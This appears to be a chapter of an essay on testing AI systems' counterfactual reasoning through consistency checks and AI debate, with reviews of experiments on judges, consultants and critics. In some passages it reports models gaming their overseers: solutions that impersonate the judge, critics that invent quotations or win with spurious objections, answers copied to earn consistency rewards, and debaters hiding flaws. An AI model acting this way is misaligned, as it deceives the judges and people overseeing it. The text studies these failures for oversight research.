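Of the batteries charged slowly, 60% were still in good condition, compared with 32% of those charged quickly. But the technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the newer line, which were better anyway, so the line is a confounder. To find the success rate if every battery were charged slowly, we weight each line's success rate under slow charging by the line's share of all 500 batteries, which gives 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781, or 53%. The same calculation for fast charging gives 45%. The real advantage of slow charging is therefore about 7 points, although the raw difference is 28.

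The models got nearly all of these questions right, and their direct answers matched their indirect ones. The two exceptions both involved another set of batteries. When asked what the success rate would be if every battery were charged slowly, DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67%, which was the rate among the batteries that technicians had *chosen* to charge slowly. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging. Yet both models had given the correct rate and share for each production line, and DeepSeek's own figures implied the right answer of 60.5%.

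Here, a consistency check exposed a confusion between observing and intervening, and it would have done so even if nobody had known the right answer. That is encouraging, although the comparison included only five sets of batteries. The question also stated that the production line was the only confounder, while a question about the stock market comes with no such statement. A model that overlooked the line altogether could have answered 67% both times and passed the check.

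On the other questions, the models differed more:

| Model | Average gap between direct and indirect answers | Average error when the gap was at most 0.1 | Average error when the gap was over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
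| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

All the figures are in log-odds, and the errors are for the direct answers. The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average. They had only two and four large gaps, so their last figures mean little. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with better agreement. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens, or pieces of words, per answer, and DeepSeek used almost 17,000.

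Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is mechanical. If the direct and indirect answers are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth, so a large gap guarantees a large error in at least one of them. A small gap guarantees nothing, because both answers can be wrong together. Even the answers with the smallest gaps were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, which is 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. (Some of that comes from questions that used words like "usually", which the models had to turn into numbers.)

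Knowing that an answer is unreliable also isn't enough to correct it. When Gemini's answers disagreed badly, the indirect one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with only 28% for Haiku. Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings. GLM's gaps tended to change direction between wordings, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps mostly persisted, so asking again wouldn't help, just as majority voting didn't remove the repeated errors about policies.

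### Changing a premise and changing it back

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed double counterfactual consistency, a check that uses counterfactuals directly and needs no probabilities. The model first answers a question, such as whether 6 is divisible by 2. It then changes a premise, such as by supposing that 6 is prime, and answers again. It then reverses the change and answers a third time. Since the third question is about the original situation, the first and third answers should match.

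A model can give wrong answers and still pass, because the check compares its answers only with each other. The researchers regard this as an advantage, since it separates the ability to follow a changed premise from the knowledge needed for the first answer. They tested six fairly small models on mathematics and programming problems. On a well-known set of school mathematics problems, most models were more accurate than consistent, which suggests they had memorised some of the answers. On the programming problems, the pattern was mostly reversed.

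The check can also serve as a filter. If the first and third answers differ, the model tries again until they agree, which took about four attempts on average. Filtering improved results on mathematics problems with an added condition but made little difference on the ordinary ones. On programming problems with a changed premise, it helped the Llama models and hurt the others.

Lin and colleagues also used agreement as a reward in training, and found that the model could learn to give the same answer twice without doing the reasoning. All three answers were in one piece of text, so the model had access to the first when it wrote the third. Stopping the training early limited the problem. Generating each answer in a separate conversation would prevent this copying but take more compute.

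The study included no questions about history, but its method could be applied to the crash. The tester would ask whether a large fall was likely that Thursday, ask again supposing that the Democrats had lost, and ask a third time supposing that they had won after all. Lin and colleagues expect the third answer to depend on a sound second one, but here it needn't. A system that blames the vote may answer "yes, no, yes", and a system that blames debt may answer "yes, yes, yes". Both pass, even though they disagree on the second answer, which is the one we wanted to know.

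### Seven ways for a crisis to end

Experts on real history also break the rules of probability when they judge what might have happened. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, first printed in 2001, Tetlock and Lebow (2017) asked specialists how likely a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had been at different points in the crisis, and how likely a more violent one had been. The two probabilities added up to roughly 1, as they should. But when the researchers split the violent outcome into six more specific ones, according to where the fighting took place, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons, the specialists found each of them fairly plausible, and the probabilities of all seven outcomes added up to well over 1.

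Suppose a historian gives a peaceful end 70% and a violent one 30%. Asked separately, the same historian gives 20% to fighting confined to Cuba, 15% to a wider conventional war and 10% to a nuclear one. These three add up to 45%, which brings the total with the peaceful end to 115%. The historian may have forgotten some routes to war and set the 30% too low, or each vivid story may have seemed more likely than it was, as the invasion of Poland did to Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. The total shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but not how dangerous the crisis was.

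It also shows how a writer could influence a reader without stating anything false. An author can make 1962 look like a narrow escape by describing the possible wars one at a time, or make the outcome look certain by mentioning "some other outcome" only once. A tester should ask for a judgment of the alternatives together and of each one separately, and rely on the judgment less the further apart the answers are. Tetlock and Lebow had hoped that thinking through alternatives would weaken experts' belief that history had to turn out as it did. It did, but it also made the experts' judgments less coherent.

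### Two coherent accounts of the crash

The forecaster in our first table was coherent and thought a Democratic victory would make a crash far more likely. Suppose a second forecaster thinks the market was so fragile that it had a 30% chance of falling whoever won. Both forecasters give the Democrats a 60% chance of winning.

| | The vote mattered | The vote didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fall if the Democrats win | 30% | 30% |
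| Chance of a fall if they lose | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of a fall, before the result is known | 19% | 30% |
| Chance of a Democratic win followed by a fall | 18% | 18% |
| Brier score for Thursday, given the election result | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Both columns satisfy every rule in this section, but they have opposite implications for the causal claim. The formula for the probability of necessity gives the first column a chance of at least 1 − 2/30, or 93%, that the crash would not have happened without the Democratic victory. For the second column, that chance is zero if we assume that the victory couldn't have prevented a crash that would otherwise have happened.

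The crash doesn't help us choose between the two accounts. Before the election, the forecasters disagreed about the overall chance of a fall, but only because they disagreed about what would follow a Democratic defeat, which didn't happen. Each gave an 18% chance to what did happen. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.30, or 1 to 1, so anyone who started with even odds should still have even odds.

A tester could reply by asking more questions. Paleka and colleagues expect a forecaster to find it hard to satisfy many rules without a consistent picture of the world, and more questions would reveal inconsistencies in some false accounts. If the second forecaster gave every Thursday a 30% chance of such a fall, ten Thursdays in a row without one would have a probability of only 3%, yet the Nasdaq had gone 19 months without a day this bad. The forecaster would therefore have to explain what was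 special about this Thursday apart from the vote.

The Straits Times reported that the index closed nearly 12% below its October record, so it was already about 7% below that record before Thursday. According to The Korea Times, the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, reached a record during the sell-off. Both facts fit the explanation that the market was fragile and indebted. But the first forecaster can easily answer that investors had been selling since October because they expected the Democrats to win, and that lenders were worried about CoreWeave because its data centres might now face delays. The same article cites an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028.

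Each forecaster's account now accommodates the other's best evidence and is still coherent. Further questions would eventually catch a careless forecaster in a contradiction, but a skilled one can keep adjusting the parts of the story that nobody can observe. An AI system trained for consistency would presumably get better at making these adjustments, whichever account it started with.

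## Debate between AI systems

Even a coherent account of the crash may have a weak point that the tester never thinks to ask about. A second AI system with an incentive to find it might do better. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which one wins.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two systems state their answers and take turns making short statements, and the one the judge picks earns a reward. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, systems that practise against each other should learn that honest answers win.

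Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear every detail of both trips, because each debater attacks the other's weakest point.

### Cornering a liar

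Debate works best when the debaters can keep cutting a claim in half. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. Bob asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves. At least one of those must also be false, so Bob picks a false one and asks Alice to split that range again. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. The same judge could settle only the problems in NP if they checked one system's answer instead, and most computer scientists believe NP is a smaller class.

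Irving and colleagues also tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two debaters who could see the whole picture each claimed a different digit, one of them truthfully, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. A debate about the crash should likewise make both sides say at the start what would have happened without the vote, so that neither can change its story partway through.

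The debaters chose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them. Irving and colleagues consider this restriction essential. They point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed on heads if the coin is never revealed.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Splitting a claim into parts helps only if the honest debater can tell which part is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues discuss cases where the debater can't in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Barnes described this problem in 2020 after it had come up in experiments. Suppose Alice claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong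 about some range but not which one, so he challenges a range more or less at random and probably loses.

An AI system could similarly defend a false account of the crash by spreading it over two hundred statements about loans, trades and forecasts. If only one is false, a judge who checks five at random has a 2.5% chance of finding it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one a person can judge directly. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger.

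Suppose an argument has ten steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each step is 90% likely to be true but that the argument as a whole fails. Whichever step Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller steps, his next error will be about 1 percentage point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it.

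However, Bob can also defeat some true arguments. The proof guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its steps have only small effects on its conclusion. The 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, most studies will still support it even if just under a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. But an explanation can also be a chain of steps, such as that the vote alarmed investors, who cut their forecasts, which forced indebted funds to sell. Chains like this are the least stable kind of argument, because they collapse if any one step fails. It seems fair for debate to penalize them, given how easily people believe them.

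*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt, an unsuccessful one, to train language models in this kind of debate, using questions about long passages. The prover hardly changed its behaviour, its smaller claims drifted away from the original one, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, but they don't think the result refutes the theory. Their models were very small and their debates short, so they never tested whether a prover could hide a flaw.

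### One adviser or two

Researchers usually measure whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023. As *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, the judge had to answer questions about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it, while the debaters had read it and could show the judge certified quotations. Judges did better with debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors with human consultants occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and so became less accurate, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports.

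In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions, instead of debates about stories. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones". They took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each with three rounds in which they could question the AI systems. The systems were all versions of GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite.

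Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The consultancy average hides large movements in both directions:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 18.9% |

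The second row covers 140 sessions in which the judge began with the correct answer and a consultant argued against it. About half of these judges abandoned the correct answer. Consultants with the right answer did better, persuading three quarters of the judges who disagreed with them. But if a consultant is equally likely to be right or wrong, one who changes a judge's mind is right only about 60% of the time.

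Among judges who started with the correct answer, 12% to 20% abandoned it after a debate, depending on how confident they had been, compared with 27% to 41% after a consultancy. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better with debate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that with debate and worse with consultancy.

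### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

The judges in that experiment were right more often than not before they heard any arguments. For a harder test, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote questions on ten subjects that few people know well. They chose judges so that about half began with the wrong general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each judge then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for some research and lost interest.

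After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Because of how the researchers chose the judges, we wouldn't expect the general public to get the same scores. The debate group also started below 50%, so random guessing would have raised its score a little. In another group, 58.4% correctly answered a question about a related fact after the debate, with an error range of 49% to 67%.

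Several judges together did better than one. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. With weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more influence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy, as judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Letting the judges discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

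AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which might be chance, and a small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold the right or the wrong general belief. With the wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and only 8% afterwards. (It may just have been playing the part it was given.)

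The researchers then formed panels of AI judges with opposing beliefs, had them discuss the debate, and recorded how often judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer.

| Panel | Minority was right and switched | Minority was wrong and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
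| Seven judges from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When the judges were all copies of one model, wrong majorities persuaded more judges to switch than right majorities did, even though the judges who switched to the wrong answer had been more confident on average. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, but the reversal is clearly more than chance only with seven judges. The judges on these mixed panels were also given different personal backgrounds to act out, so we don't know whether the models or the backgrounds caused the reversal. Requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. As we saw with panels of experts, voting can't correct a mistake that the judges share, and these results suggest that discussion can spread a mistake to other judges.

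### A critic who knows more than the judge

Debate may have helped in the experiments with hidden stories mainly because the debaters quoted passages that the judge couldn't look up. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 by letting AI judges see the same material as the debaters on many tasks. On those tasks, debate helped less, and judges didn't consistently do better with it than when they answered alone.

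Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate still helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the first model defended its own solution without a critic, so it was never assigned a false answer to defend. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

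In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often summarised its objections as if they were testimony. Without a critic, one of these judges did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts, compared with 31% or less when there was a critic. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same team, added mathematics problems and reported that the judge also needs a minimum level of ability.

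Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is better than the judge before relying on a debate. Nobody can do this for the crash, because the measurement requires an answer key. Even if the critic is better than the judge on questions about corporate debt and local ballot measures, it may be no better at estimating what the Nasdaq would have done without the vote.

The critic could still be useful. Elasky and colleagues hope critics will learn to expose hidden causal assumptions and confounders in scientific proposals, though they haven't tested this. A judge could check many of these objections without deciding the whole question.

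### Training systems to win

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, but most of the experiments above used models that had not been trained to debate. An early exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained through self-play. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether debate can stop a model from learning to fool its judge.

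In one experiment, researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge as its reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. Partway through training, nearly every solution contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed there. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3%.

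The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge readily accepted them. Giving the first model a chance to reply helped. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless the models are restricted. They report that Wells and colleagues, in a similar experiment, also saw solutions improve while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

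A dishonest critic is a serious problem when we want a verdict on an explanation, because a critic that has learned to attack everything will attack the true explanation too. It does limited harm if we only want better solutions to mathematics problems.

Carro and colleagues cite an argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Hindsight bias is one such error. If judges tend to feel that a crash was inevitable, a system trained to win debates about crashes could learn to encourage that feeling, whether or not it is accurate. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries might help, but hindsight bias would probably affect the whole jury.

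### Did the minimum wage rise cost jobs?

All these experiments had an answer key, and many also gave the debaters a source to quote. The following invented example shows how debate changes without an answer key. A city raises its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour in January, and by December the number of restaurant jobs has fallen from 50,000 to 48,000. Alice argues that the increase reduced the number of jobs, and Bob argues that it didn't.

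Bob first disputes the figure of 48,000, which comes from a survey that may have missed new restaurants. Alice asks the judge to check payroll tax records, which show the same number, so she wins this exchange.

Alice then points to a neighbouring city that kept its old minimum wage and lost only 1% of its restaurant jobs. At that rate, the first city would have had 49,500 jobs in December, so the rise eliminated 1,500. Bob objects that the neighbour had been growing faster for years. The judge looks up the previous ten years, finds that restaurant employment in the two cities had moved together, and sides with Alice again.

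Bob next brings up a convention centre that closed in March, whose visitors used to eat all over the city. Alice replies that restaurants near the centre lost only 300 jobs. The records confirm this, but they don't show how many of the other 1,700 lost jobs had depended on the centre's visitors. Old card payments might give the judge a rough estimate.

The main question is still what would have happened if the minimum wage had stayed at $12. Alice says that the two cities, which had moved together for ten years, would have done so for another year. Bob says that restaurants would have cut 2,000 jobs even at the old wage, because the convention centre had closed. Neither can quote a record of this city with the convention centre closed and the minimum wage still at $12, because the city raised the wage.

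| Point in dispute | Can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Restaurants lost 2,000 jobs | Yes, payroll tax records |
| The two cities had moved together for ten years | Yes, older employment records |
| Restaurants near the convention centre lost 300 jobs | Yes, records by neighbourhood |
| The closure hurt restaurants elsewhere in the city | Partly, from card payments |
| Without the rise, the city would have lost 500 jobs (Alice) or 2,000 (Bob) | No |

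Alice has won both of the exchanges that the evidence could settle outright, and a judge might reasonably declare her the winner. But if Bob is right about the last row, the rise cost no jobs. The method worked for prime numbers because a false total must contain a false part, and the judge can eventually reach it. Here, everything the judge can check in Alice's account is true, and the account may still be false. The final premise is the coin that nobody reveals. (Synthetic control depends on the same kind of premise.)

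The debate was still worth holding because it removed two bad objections and showed the judge exactly where the disagreement lies. Bob could also have exposed an invented survey if Alice had relied on one.

The original proposal would also let a debater give a better answer by admitting that they don't know. Irving and colleagues don't want to assign sides, and they would tell the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Alice could say that the records are compatible with a loss of 1,500 jobs and with no loss at all, and Bob would win only by finding evidence that rules one of these out. Rahman and colleagues assigned opposing answers, as did Carro and colleagues, so their debaters couldn't respond like this. The judge would have to distinguish justified ignorance from laziness. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if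 the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything.

Prover-estimator debate would end at the same premise. Bob would give a probability that the two cities would have kept moving together, Alice would call it too low, and a person would decide. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate treat these human judgments as defining what is correct. The proofs therefore protect a judge from being misled about what follows from the judgments, but they don't help if the judgments are wrong. The person deciding about the two cities has no more access to the missing year than Alice or Bob.

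### Questions without agreed answers

Researchers have mostly avoided debates of this kind because they couldn't score the judges. Carro and colleagues name one exception, their own 2025 study of subjective questions, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. The questions had no correct answers, so the study measured how persuasive the debaters were and how this related to their prior beliefs. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for positions they already held. The study also gave evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second, so the 2026 experiments had both debaters speak at once.

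Debaters' advantage in defending what they believe would help if their beliefs were usually true. But a system that had learned the mistaken story about Khrushchev and Kennedy would defend it better than the correct one. Using two copies of the same system, as Rahman and Carro did, wouldn't remove this bias, because both copies would be better at defending the same side. If the debate were run many times, one explanation would keep winning, but we would expect the same result if that explanation were true.
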